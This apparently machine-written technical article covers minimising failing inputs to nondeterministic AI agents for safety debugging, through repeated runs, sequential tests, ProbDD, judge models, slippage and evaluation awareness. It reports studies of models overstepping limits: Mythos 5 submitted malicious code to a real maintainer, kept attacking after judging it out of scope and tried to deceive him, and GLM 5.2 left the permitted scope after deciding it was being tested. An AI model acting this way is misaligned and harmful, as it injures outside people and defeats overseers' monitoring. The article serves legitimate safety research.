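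When a failure is rare, starting from a prefix can save most of the runs. If the failure probability is 1 per cent from the start but 20 per cent after step 12, a search that starts every run from step 12 needs 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of a failure. This search finds only the parts of the input needed to cause the failure from step 12 onwards. A part that mattered only because it led the agent to step 12 will look removable, so the developer still has to test the reduced input from the beginning.

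### Stopping once the answer is clear

A fixed sample wastes runs when the verdict is settled early. Under the rule of ten failures in 20, a candidate that has passed 11 times can no longer qualify. Stopping at the eleventh pass or the tenth failure therefore gives the same verdict as completing all 20 runs. With early stopping, a candidate that fails 20 per cent of the time needs about 14 runs on average, and one that fails 60 per cent of the time needs about 16. The file-agent search accepts four candidates and rejects twelve, so its total falls from 320 runs to about 229.

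The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, saves more by stopping when the evidence is strong enough instead of when the verdict is certain. The developer chooses a failure probability p₀ that is typical of a bad candidate, a probability p₁ that is typical of a good one, and two acceptable error rates. The first, α, is the chance of accepting a bad candidate, and the second, β, is the chance of rejecting a good one. After f failing and s passing runs, the score is

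S = f · ln(p₁/p₀) + s · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

The score S is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the results' probability under p₁ to their probability under p₀. The search accepts the candidate when S reaches ln((1 − β)/α), rejects it when S falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise runs it again.

For p₀ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.6 and error rates of 5 per cent, each failure adds ln 3 (1.10) and each pass subtracts ln 2 (0.69). The limits are ±ln 19 (±2.94). One candidate's runs might go as follows.

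| Run | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | −0.69 |
| 2 | Failure | 0.41 |
| 3 | Failure | 1.50 |
| 4 | Pass | 0.81 |
| 5 | Failure | 1.91 |
| 6 | Failure | 3.01: accept |

Three failures in a row would have been enough for acceptance, and five passes in a row for rejection.

Wald's approximation for the average number of runs divides the average final score by the average change per run. For a candidate that fails in 60 per cent of runs, the score rises by an average of 0.38 per run, which gives about seven runs. For one that fails in 20 per cent, it falls by an average of 0.33, which gives about eight. The true averages are a little higher, at about eight and nine, because the last run usually carries the score past the limit. The smallest fixed sample that keeps both error rates below 5 per cent is 17 runs, with a threshold of seven failures. A standard approximation gives about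 13 runs, which is slightly too few.

Error rates of 5 per cent are too high for the file-agent search. A test set to those rates actually accepts a bad candidate about 3.5 per cent of the time, but over twelve bad candidates the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is still about 35 per cent. The developer can set α to 0.3 per cent and β to 13 per cent, which are the error rates of the rule of ten in 20. The limits become 5.67 and −2.04. On average, accepting a good candidate takes about 14 runs and rejecting a bad one takes fewer than seven. Three passes in a row are enough to reject a candidate. The search needs about 135 runs instead of 320, with roughly the same reliability. Most of the reduction comes from rejections, which are quick and make up three-quarters of the verdicts.

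The test works less well when a candidate's failure probability lies between the two chosen values. With the symmetrical limits, the score of a candidate that fails 40 per cent of the time barely drifts in either direction, so the test takes longest to decide and is about equally likely to accept or reject it. A cap on the number of runs keeps such candidates from using up the budget. As with a fixed sample, the runs that led to acceptance tend to overstate the failure probability, so estimating it for the final input still requires fresh runs.

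### Predicting which pieces can go

Testing fewer candidates saves every run that the skipped candidates would have needed. A ranking can reduce the number of candidates before the search starts, and two newer variants of ddmin reduce it during the search by learning from earlier verdicts.

Probabilistic delta debugging (ProbDD) estimates the probability that each piece of the input is needed for the failure, and updates these estimates after every test.

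1. Sort the pieces from the lowest probability to the highest, with ties in random order.
2. For every s, calculate the expected gain from removing the first s pieces together: E(s) = s × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₛ). The product is the estimated chance that none of them is needed.
3. Remove the number of pieces with the highest expected gain and test what remains.
4. If the failure persists, discard those pieces for good. If it disappears, divide the probability of each piece in the group by 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₛ), which raises it, and put the pieces back.

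If the group held a single piece, that piece's probability becomes 1 and the search never tries to remove it again. The search stops when every remaining piece has a probability of 1.

This example again assumes that the file agent deletes the backups exactly when pieces 3 and 6 of its eight pieces are both present. Each piece starts with an estimated 0.3 probability of being needed to trigger the failure. Trying to remove one, two, three or four pieces would remove an expected 0.70, 0.98, 1.03 or 0.96 pieces respectively, so the search first tries removing three. The table breaks ties in numerical order.

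| Test | Pieces removed | Backups deleted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | No | Their probabilities rise to 0.46 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | No | Their probabilities rise to 0.46 |
| 3 | 7, 8 | Yes | Discard both |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Yes | Discard both |
| 5 | 3, 4 | No | Their probabilities rise to 0.65 |
| 6 | 5, 6 | No | Their probabilities rise to 0.65 |
| 7 | 3 | No | Keep piece 3 |
| 8 | 4 | Yes | Discard |
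| 9 | 5 | Yes | Discard |
| 10 | 6 | No | Keep piece 6 |

The search takes ten tests, compared with 16 for ddmin. At 20 runs each, that saves 120 runs.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) investigates why ProbDD is faster than ddmin. It attributes the difference to ProbDD skipping two kinds of test that rarely succeed. One kind keeps a single block and discards everything else, and the other retries removing a block whose removal has already failed. In the paper's example, ddmin needs 30 tests to remove one line from an eight-line Python program. Fourteen of those tests keep a single block, and none of them reproduces the crash.

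ProbDD's probabilities turned out to matter little. If all the pieces have the same probability p, the expected gain s(1 − p)ˢ is highest when (1 − p)ˢ equals 1/e, about 0.37. A failed removal therefore multiplies p by about 1/(1 − 0.37), or 1.58, whatever its value was. Each probability is in effect a count of the failed attempts to remove that piece. Zhang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with counters, and the simpler version performed as well as ProbDD on 76 benchmarks. The random order of tied pieces made no significant difference either.

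ProbDD does not guarantee a 1-minimal result. A piece that could not be removed early in the search may become removable once other pieces are gone, as with variable declarations in a program, but by then ProbDD has fixed its probability at 1. In a nondeterministic system, wrongly rejecting a removal even once has the same effect. The final retest recommended for stored verdicts, which removes each piece on its own, can catch both problems.

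### Skipping tests that will probably pass

Tao and Xue's method, probabilistic monotonicity assessment, keeps ddmin's order of tests but skips some of them. When a candidate is part of a larger one that has already passed, the program skips it with probability

C(M) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴹ),

where M starts at zero. Each time a new candidate fails, the program checks whether any larger candidate that contains it passed earlier. If one did, the failure contradicts monotonicity and M falls by one. Otherwise M rises by one. The chance of skipping therefore starts at 50 per cent and grows to 73, 88 and 95 per cent after one, two and three consistent failures.

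In Tao and Xue's worked example, an eight-line C program prints "10" where it should print "7". Plain ddmin runs 28 tests to reduce it to two lines, and the new method skips 16 of them. However, 11 of those 16 repeat earlier tests, which a program that stores verdicts would skip anyway, so the new method saves only five more.

They compared it with ProbDD and CHISEL, which uses machine learning to order ddmin's tests. All three reduced 30 C programs, 20 of which triggered compiler faults.

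| Tool | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| CHISEL | 13,612 |
| CHISEL with monotonicity assessment | 2,875 |
| ProbDD | 2,688 |

ProbDD and monotonicity assessment each cut the number of tests by about four-fifths. For the six programs that reached the three-hour time limit, the counts include only the tests run before the cutoff, not all those needed to finish. Monotonicity assessment took 22 per cent less time on average than ProbDD despite running slightly more tests, because it spends less computation on choosing them. That advantage disappears for agents, because running an agent once takes far longer than choosing the next candidate, so ProbDD's smaller number of tests matters more. Combining the two methods gave almost no further benefit.

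Skipping misleads the search when a larger candidate passes for a reason that does not apply to a smaller one. In one compiler case, the program skipped four candidates that would have failed, and the final result was 1.3 per cent larger than CHISEL's. One was skipped because a larger candidate did not compile, as it used a label that the search had removed. For the other three, an `if` statement in the larger candidate had hidden the fault. The user's request to keep all backups would have the same effect on the file agent. The agent passes while that request is in the input, so the search may skip a candidate without it that would have failed.

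Random verdicts distort the count M as well. If the search wrongly rejects a candidate and later finds that part of it fails, it records a monotonicity violation that never happened. It then skips fewer tests than it safely could.

### Sharing out parallel runs

Developers who run candidates in parallel must decide which to run first, because ddmin needs only one that meets the acceptance rule. Clapp and colleagues compared several ways of dividing their 15 emulators among candidates, using an acceptance rule of 18 successes in 20 runs.

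In the paper's example, three candidates are waiting to be tested. Completing all 20 runs of one candidate before moving to the next takes four rounds and 50 runs. Sharing the emulators equally and dropping a candidate at its third unsuccessful run takes three rounds and 45 runs. Using early results to allocate the remaining runs reduces both numbers further. After five runs each, the candidates have succeeded four, two and five times. A simple heuristic gives the third candidate 13 more runs, just enough to reach 18 successes, and gives the first candidate the two left over. All 13 succeed, so the search continues after two rounds and 30 runs.

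Clapp and colleagues also calculated the best schedule by treating the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. The state records each candidate's successes and failures so far. An action divides the next 15 runs among the candidates, and each round carries a penalty of one point. The probability of each outcome comes from the success rates found in the trial search. Because the number of completed runs only grows, the program can work backwards from the final states to find the best action for every earlier one.

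Five candidates with up to 20 runs each have more than 600 billion possible states. Merging equivalent states reduced this to 729,709, but solving for them still took 83 hours on four virtual machines, compared with 43 minutes for four candidates. The calculation only has to be done once for each combination of acceptance rule and number of emulators. The program used the heuristic when more than five candidates were waiting.

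| Apps | Scheduling | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Heuristic | 30.2 | 24 h 34 min |
| Google Play | Markov decision process | 29.9 | 23 h 49 min |
| Open source | Heuristic | 26.4 | 14 h 8 min |
| Open source | Markov decision process | 24.6 | 13 h 22 min |

The calculated schedule was only 3 to 5 per cent faster than the heuristic, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the nine screens where the researchers tried both the heuristic and equal sharing, the heuristic reduced the average time from about 29 hours to 19, although the searches did not always end with the same sequence.

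These schedules minimise waiting time rather than the number of runs. The calculated schedule uses all 15 emulators in every round because leaving one idle saves no time. A developer who pays for each run would leave some idle. The Markov model can account for this simply by assigning a cost to each run instead of each round, but the best schedule would then run few candidates at once.

### Provisional acceptance in elevators and a robot

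Valle and colleagues' experiments with simulated elevators and a robot are the most direct test of how to reduce the number of repeated runs on a nondeterministic system, though neither is a language model. The elevators behave differently from run to run because their dispatching program makes random choices. The robot does so because the timing of the simulated physics, the image processing and the messages between components varies slightly.

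Each of the six elevator scenarios covers a full day of traffic in one of two buildings, with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. One simulation takes about four to six minutes, so running the full input 30 times takes two to three hours. The robot has three tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, and its simulation has to run in real time.

All the algorithms begin by cutting off everything after the failure. They then search for the latest starting point from which the failure still occurs. If the second half of a day's traffic still triggers it, they halve that again. Otherwise, they put part of the removed traffic back. This search needs only about 13 candidates for 6,558 passengers, far fewer than ddmin might need, but it can only remove events from the beginning.

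The baseline algorithm runs every candidate 30 times. The original input may fail in several ways, so the program first groups the failures by their characteristics and keeps the most common group as the target.

The faster algorithm accepts a candidate provisionally after one failing run and backtracks if the candidate does not pass a later check. That failure must belong to the target group and lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the group's average. A third algorithm adds a preliminary step that looks for stable states, such as moments when every elevator stands still with its doors open. It restores the last stable state before the failure and tests whether the failure still occurs from there. If not, it tries the stable state before that.

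Valle and colleagues ran every algorithm ten times on each of the nine scenarios. The table gives the number of scenarios in which the faster algorithm did significantly better than the baseline.

| Measure | Elevator scenarios | Robot tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Less running time | 2 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Shorter final input | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| Final input fails more often | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The median running time was lower in all nine scenarios, so the savings are probably real, but ten repetitions were too few to confirm most of them. The paper gives no overall percentage for the savings. For the elevators, the savings were clearest when the original input took at least 200 seconds to reach the failure, probably because each avoided repetition then saves more time.

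Starting from stable states was less useful. It saved no significant time in any scenario and added an average of 43 minutes in one. It significantly shortened the final input in one elevator scenario. The robot is nearly always moving, so it had few clear stable states. For an agent, a natural stable state is right after a tool call finishes, before the model generates its next action.

The reduced inputs failed more often than the originals. With the faster algorithm, their median failure rate was 100 per cent on two of the robot's tracks and above 80 per cent on the third. If the same happens with agents, a search will need fewer runs per candidate as it proceeds. At a failure probability of 90 per cent, the symmetrical sequential test accepts a candidate after fewer than four runs on average, compared with eight at 60 per cent. No one has yet shown that agents behave this way, and their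 failures could instead become rarer when the search removes text that made the unsafe action seem reasonable.

Provisional acceptance would save few runs in the file-agent search, because it avoids repeated runs only for the four accepted candidates. Each of the twelve rejected candidates would still need a full set. A bad candidate fails 20 per cent of the time, so the chance that all twelve pass their first run is only 7 per cent, and the search would nearly always have to backtrack. The method suits failures that almost never happen without their real cause.

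### Reusing the start of the input

Language models allow some savings that other software does not. Serving software can store the computation for the beginning of an input and reuse it when another request starts with the same text, and providers commonly charge less for these cached tokens. Within one run, each model call repeats the previous call's input and adds to it, so the cache can cover almost everything except the newest text.

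In the 40-call run, only 49,000 of the 1.18 million input tokens are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the cost of the run falls from $2.36 to about $0.32. Caching also combines well with the other methods. With the stricter sequential test, ProbDD's ten tests (four acceptances and six rejections) take about 95 runs in total. At $0.32 per run, the search costs about $31 instead of $755, not counting the final checks.

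Runs of the same candidate can also reuse the cache because they share the same starting input, so they should be run close together, before the server discards the cached text. Different candidates share only the text before the first removed piece, so a candidate without piece 8 can reuse pieces 1 to 7, but one without piece 1 can reuse only the text before piece 1.

Xin and colleagues showed that an output may depend on how much of the prompt the server has cached, so prompt caching can slightly affect results. Caching complete responses is a much worse mistake. Some testing tools save the model's answer and return it whenever the same input is repeated. Twenty runs of a candidate would then be one run counted 20 times, and every candidate would appear to fail either always or never.

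### Stopping at the unsafe call

Once the file agent issues the command to delete the backups, the rest of the run cannot change the verdict. The program can therefore stop the run before the tool carries out the command, which also makes the test safer. If the agent issues the command at its tenth call and would otherwise continue to its fortieth, stopping saves 88 per cent of that run's input tokens.

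Stopping each run once it fails shortens only the failing runs. In the file-agent search with 20 runs per candidate, about 96 of the 320 runs fail, so stopping those at the tenth call would reduce total computation by roughly a quarter. Stopping the other runs there too would save much more, but it would miss any backup deletions after the tenth call. Missing them would lower the measured failure probability, most of all for candidates that make the agent slower to act.

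Stopping also gives a false result if the call alone does not show whether the failure occurred. The command might only list what it would delete, or apply to a second copy of the backups. The agent might have been about to create a new backup first. In the AISI incident, proposing a code change was an ordinary action on an open-source site. It was serious because of the malicious code in the change and the later attempt to deceive the maintainer. The failure check therefore has to cover the call's contents and, for some failures, what happens afterwards.

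### Cheaper stand-in models

A developer can search with a cheaper model and use the original only to check the result. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much per run, a 320-run search on it costs as much as 32 runs on the original. If the search returns {3, 6}, the developer tests that input and its two single-piece reductions on the original model, which takes another 60 runs. The total cost is equivalent to 92 runs on the original, instead of 320.

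This works only if the same pieces cause the failure in both models. Earlier results cast doubt on that, since prompts that researchers minimised on one model often failed on another. The AISI figures suggest a more basic problem, which is that a search on another model may have no failing input to start from. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, while five of the other models took none in 44 runs between them.

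Even when both models fail, the stand-in may need different pieces to do so. If it deletes the backups as soon as it reads that they are temporary, the search will drop the user's permission in piece 3 and return {6}. The original model does not fail on {6}, which reveals the mistake but not which piece is missing. If the stand-in instead needs a piece that the original does not, the result still makes the original fail, so the error can go unnoticed unless the developer also tests the result on the original with each piece removed. A safer approach is to use the stand-in only to choose the order in which the developer tests candidates on the original. A wrong prediction then adds some runs but cannot remove a piece the original needs.

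### Reading the probability of the action

A developer can measure the probability of some failures without repeated runs. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the file agent's next token decides whether it deletes the backups or asks the user, one pass through the model gives the probability of deletion, such as 0.60. Twenty runs would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.11. One pass replaces many more runs when the failure is rare. A failure with a probability of 0.01 would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

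A command usually consists of several tokens, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The developer also has to calculate them at the agent's temperature.

Reading the probability of a failing action directly from the model is misleading when the model reasons or calls tools before it acts. Suppose the agent first writes a plan. In 60 per cent of runs, the plan leads towards deletion, and the agent then issues the delete command with probability 0.98. In the other 40 per cent, that probability is 0.03. The overall failure probability is 0.60, but a developer who reads the command's probability after a single plan will see either 0.98 or 0.03. Reusing the recorded plan is worse, because it already commits the agent to the deletion.

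A partial remedy is to let the model write a new plan on each run and then average the probability of the command over those plans. This removes the randomness of the final choice but not of the plan, so it saves hardly any runs in this example. It saves more when the plan leaves the choice open, for example when most plans give the command a probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

The agent may also have several ways to delete the backups, such as removing the folder, emptying it or formatting the disk, so the probability of one exact command is only a lower limit on the failure probability. Removing a piece of the input may make the agent switch from one command to another, and the search will then wrongly count the piece as necessary for the deletion.

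## Whether the reduced input fails for the same reason

A minimisation search preserves whatever its failure check detects. If the check only tests whether the backups still exist, the search accepts any input that leads to their deletion, even if the agent now deletes them for a different reason.

### Checking actions or reading text

A developer can write the failure check as a rule about tool calls, a test of the final state, or instructions to a judge model. A rule that flags commands deleting the backup folder takes almost no compute and always returns the same result on the same log, but it misses any command that nobody thought to list. A test of the final state catches the deletion however it was done, but only after it has happened. A judge model can assess things the other two can't, such as whether the agent misled the user about what it had deleted.

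The agent's own explanations can mislead a judge. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied Mythos 5's attempted attack on an open-source maintainer during AISI's July 2026 tests. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four pieces added, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

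A check based on the model's answers would have given a very different picture from one based on its actions. Searching the reasoning for harmful intent would not have worked well either, because only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning seemed to justify it.

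No published study seems to have compared the two kinds of check on the same runs. These results still support using a rule to check the action itself, and a judge only for questions the rule can't settle.

### False alarms when failures are rare

*DDOR*, the study of wrongful refusals, tested its judge against three human safety experts. They labelled 400 responses from its searches, 200 that the judge had flagged as refusals and 200 that it had not. By majority vote, the experts agreed with 194 of the flags and all 200 of the other verdicts. This gives an F1 score of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real refusals that the judge finds.

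The result looks less reassuring for rare failures, because safe runs then greatly outnumber failing ones and create more chances for false alarms. Suppose a judge flags every real failure and 3 per cent of safe runs. The 3 per cent is an assumption, since DDOR's sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses regardless of how often each occurred. On 200 failing and 200 safe runs, this judge would raise 206 flags, 97 per cent of them correct. If the true failure probability is 2 per cent, 1,000 runs contain 20 failures and 980 safe runs. The judge flags all 20 failures and about 29 safe runs, so about 60 per cent of its flags are false.

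It takes a lot of testing to rule out false alarms. A judge that raises none on 200 safe runs could still have a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent. If the true failure probability were 2 per cent, about 42 per cent of that judge's flags would be false.

False alarms can ruin a search for a rare failure. The rule of two failures in 200 runs was meant for an action that occurs in 2 per cent of runs. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, a candidate that never causes the action is flagged six times on average and passes 98 per cent of the time, so the search would remove every piece that matters. The same false-alarm rate does little harm when failures are common. Under the rule of ten failures in 20 runs, it raises the chance of accepting a candidate with a 20 per cent failure probability from about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent.

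When failures are rare, a person can read the flagged runs and count only confirmed failures. A good candidate would produce about ten flags in 200 runs, and reading ten logs is usually easier than doing the hundreds of extra runs needed to distinguish a 5 per cent flag rate from a 3 per cent one.

Developers also have to validate the judge on the exact task it will perform. DDOR's judge was very good at recognising refusals, but when the researchers used it to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, it wrongly flagged 75 per cent of the harmless ones, many of which were designed to look dangerous.

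### Slippage

Even with a perfectly accurate check, a search can drift to an input that fails in a different way from the original. This is called slippage. MacIver (2019), in a blog post on test-case reduction, says good failure checks are hard to write because of slippage and because shortened inputs may be invalid.

Suppose the file agent's backups are in a folder with an uninformative name, and a ninth piece of the input is a listing that identifies it as the backup folder. With the listing, the agent deletes the folder in 60 per cent of runs if the input also contains the user's permission (piece 3) and the false description (piece 6). Without the listing, nothing identifies the large folder as backups, and the agent deletes it in 70 per cent of runs, whatever else the input contains.

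The first candidate that ddmin tests is {1, 2, 3, 4}, which lacks the listing. It meets the rule of ten in 20 about 98 per cent of the time. From then on, every candidate leads to the deletion in 70 per cent of runs, and the search ends with one arbitrary piece. The developer might conclude that the agent deletes backups whenever someone asks for more space, and then try to fix the problem by labelling the folder, even though it was already labelled when the original failure happened.

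Holmes, Groce and Alipour, in *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, measured how often this happens in ordinary software. They planted pairs of faults in a small Python program and reduced 7,500 failing tests with ddmin. In slightly over 8 per cent of cases, the reduced test detected a different set of faults from the original. The rate was much higher for a few pairs of faults, at up to 83 per cent.

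On Mozilla's JavaScript engine, only three of 113 tests failed for a different reason after ddmin removed whole lines. An earlier study of the same engine estimated 23 per cent, using a more aggressive program that also removed single characters and simplified the code. Holmes and colleagues attribute the difference to that program. If they are right, cutting a prompt word by word is more likely to change the cause of the failure than removing whole messages.

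A narrower check can prevent slippage. For the file agent, the check could require that the agent identified the folder as the backups before deleting it. The search would then keep the listing and return {3, 6, 9}. *The Impact of Program Reduction on Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes a similar fix for a software test with several assertions, or conditions to check. Removing code made an earlier assertion fail instead of the original one, and splitting the test into four solved the problem.

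A check can also be too narrow. If the agent mentions the backups in only half of the runs in which it has information that the folder contains them, the measured failure rate of the original input falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The rule requiring at least ten failures in 20 runs would then reject a candidate that fails as often as the original 95 per cent of the time. A developer who changes the check therefore has to measure the original input's failure rate again and set a new threshold.

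Another remedy is to group the failures by type, as Valle and colleagues did for elevators and a robot, or to compare the full range of outcomes. The table shows invented results for 20 runs of each input.

| How the run ends | Full input | {3, 6, 9} | Full input without the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the folder, knowing it holds the backups | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Deletes the folder as unknown data | 0 | 0 | 14 |
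| Frees space elsewhere | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Asks the user | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows show that the third input causes a different failure, which the similar totals of 12, 12 and 14 deletions do not reveal. Developers can make the same comparison for the intermediate inputs that the search accepted. This needs no new runs because the logs already exist, and there are usually few logs to read. The first accepted input with a new type of failure shows which removal caused the slippage.

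Holmes and colleagues suggest producing several reduced inputs instead of one. One method, blocking, removes some of the pieces in the first result from the original input, then runs ddmin again on what remains if it still fails. The other repeats ddmin with the candidates in a different random order. For the Python program, blocking recovered the lost fault in 56 per cent of slipped tests and took roughly seven times as long as a single search. Random ordering recovered it in 33 per cent and took roughly ten times as long. On the three slipped JavaScript tests, blocking recovered no faults and random ordering recovered one.

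### What a 1-minimal result establishes

If there has been no slippage and the verdicts are correct, the pieces of a 1-minimal result are sufficient to cause the failure at the measured rate with the same model, tools, system prompt and user request. Each piece is also necessary when only the other pieces in the result are present. The original input may still contain other causes of the failure.

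The original input may contain two separate minimal sets. Suppose piece 4 is a turn in which the user asked the agent to clear out anything larger than 50 GB, and that turn alone is enough to cause the deletion. The search tests {1, 2, 3, 4}, reproduces the failure and narrows the input to {4}. If the developer then rewords piece 4, the agent still deletes the backups because of pieces 3 and 6.

The developer finds the second set by blocking, which here means removing piece 4 from the full input, seeing that the failure remains, and running ddmin again to get {3, 6}. To check for other sets, the developer tests the full input without pieces 4 and 3, then without pieces 4 and 6. If both tests pass and monotonicity holds, there are no further minimal sets.

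Some pieces of an input have an effect only in combination, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the failure. In *Help, Help, I'm Being Suppressed!*, Groce, Zhang and colleagues tested compilers with random programs, leaving out each language feature half the time. Nearly every program that triggered one GCC crash contained both pointers and arrays, so removing either feature would prevent almost all of those crashes.

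Combinations can also overlap. If three files each suggest that the backups are out of date, and any two are enough to convince the agent, the search will return one pair and drop the third file. Correcting one file in that pair won't stop the failure, because the other file and the dropped one still form a pair.

A minimal result also leaves out anything that made the failure less likely. Groce and colleagues call such features suppressors and found at least one for 50 of 56 types of compiler crash. One fault made the Clang compiler run out of memory, but about two lines of code that let a program accept command-line options almost completely hid it. Groce and colleagues point out that minimisation can't distinguish suppressors from irrelevant features, because removing either leaves a failing input.

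Suppose the user had warned the file agent to be careful with backups, which reduced the failure probability from 60 to 10 per cent. The search removes the warning along with the irrelevant pieces and returns {3, 6}, which fails in 60 per cent of runs. A developer would not learn that the warning worked, although strengthening it might be the simplest repair. The higher failure rate hints that something useful was removed, but it might only mean that the shorter input contains fewer distractions. Returning the removed pieces to {3, 6} one at a time would show whether the warning reduces failures. Testing each of the seven pieces 20 times takes 140 runs.

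DDOR similarly limits its claims, describing each fragment as a minimal sufficient trigger rather than the unique root cause. It warns that different parts of a prompt may cause refusals through different mechanisms.

DDOR's experiments also show how much the surrounding text affects whether a fragment is enough to cause a refusal. Each fragment had caused a refusal on its own, but when a language model wrote new harmless prompts around single fragments, Qwen3-30B refused only about 30 per cent of them. It refused 38 per cent of prompts with two fragments and 31 per cent of those with three. The last figure may be low because a safety filter removed most of the three-fragment prompts, leaving the milder ones. A fragment that always causes a refusal by itself may therefore not cause one in most natural requests.

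### Inputs reduced to nonsense

A minimal input can be correct and still make no sense to a reader. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using the small, specialised models of the time. They kept removing the least important word from a question or sentence as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model, which still had the paragraph containing the answer, gave the same correct reply, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

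Across three tasks, the reduced texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People did much worse on the reduced questions than on the originals. On the reading task, their score fell from 81 to 32. When they had to choose between a reduced text and one with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time.

Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be uncertain about nonsense. They then trained the models to be less certain on the reduced texts. This barely changed accuracy on normal inputs, but the average length of the reduced reading-comprehension questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The longer questions are easier to read but still not very natural.

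The closest evidence for newer models is DDOR's fragments for GPT-5. These can be ungrammatical but, unlike "did", still have a recognisable topic. However, the researchers sorted the fragments into groups, and GPT-5 itself named each group's topic. Refusals may also depend on topic more than other failures do. No one seems to have repeated Feng and colleagues' comparison with human readers on a current agent.

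Shortened conversations can also seem unnatural to the model because they may contain assistant turns that it would not have written. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models continue 500 transcripts, all written by another model, in which an AI agent has already taken harmful actions. Recent models continued the harmful behaviour much less often than older ones, and they rarely commented on the earlier actions. If an agent reacts to an edited history in this way, its failure rate may fall even though the search has removed nothing relevant.

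### Whether a short input looks like a test

Inputs from real work contain old messages, half-finished tasks and irrelevant files. Minimisation removes these, so the model may be more likely to identify the input as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists rigid formatting and sterile wording among the cues that can reveal a test.

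*SayDo* (2026) comes closest to comparing thin and full scenarios. It gave models hazardous robot tasks either as a single message or as a continuing simulation that returned the results of their actions. Where the reasoning was visible, it showed suspicion of a test in 19 per cent of the single-message episodes and 6 per cent of the simulated ones. The two formats differ in more than length, and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accounted for most of the suspicion.

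That model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. If the share of episodes in which it suspected a test rose from 6 to 19 per cent and those two rates stayed the same, the overall failure rate would fall only from about 38 to 36 per cent. A search with 20 runs per candidate could not reliably detect that difference. The effect could be much larger for a model that nearly always recognises a reduced input as a test.

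Suspicion of being tested can also make failures more common. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the circumstances in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial capability test, which led it to try methods outside the permitted scope. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) likewise reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance with requests depended on whether it suspected a capability test or a safety test.

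Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real tools. Mythos 5 rarely considered that the task might be an alignment test, whereas later Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not confidently attribute the later models' lower rates to better alignment.

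Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough to rule out an effect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six open-weight models they studied. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal activity hardly predicted which responses would contain one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites evidence that such internal measurements mostly detect the format of a prompt, which makes them hard to interpret.

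A matched comparison avoids the need to determine whether the model thinks it is being tested. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends pairs of prompts that have the same content but differ in how much they resemble a test. For the file agent, a developer could run {3, 6} on its own and again among new, ordinary messages and files. If the agent fails in 60 per cent of the realistic runs and 30 per cent of the bare ones, the short input is still useful for diagnosis, but its failure rate does not describe normal use.

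### Checking a repair

A repair that works on the reduced input may fail on the original. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful example from the translation of old COBOL programs into C. When a language model could not correct a faulty translation, the researchers used delta debugging to shorten the failing test inputs and gave these to the model as clues. Their method chooses between repaired versions by counting passes on the whole set of tests, not just the shortened ones.

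An agent developer can do the same by running the repaired agent on the reduced input, the full original and new variants. The reduced input usually gives the quickest answer, because each run takes less time and the failure may occur more often. If the repair works on the reduced input but the original still fails, the original probably contains another minimal set, or the search slipped to a different failure. If the repair works on the original but the reduced input still fails, this suggests that the repair depends on something the search removed. For instance, a new instruction to obey the user's warnings about backups would have no effect if the search had removed the warning.

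The variants test whether the repair covers more than the exact wording. For the file agent, they could include a differently worded permission, another file that falsely describes important data as disposable, and a different folder at risk. Some should also contain files the agent ought to delete. Otherwise, an agent that refuses every deletion would appear fully repaired.

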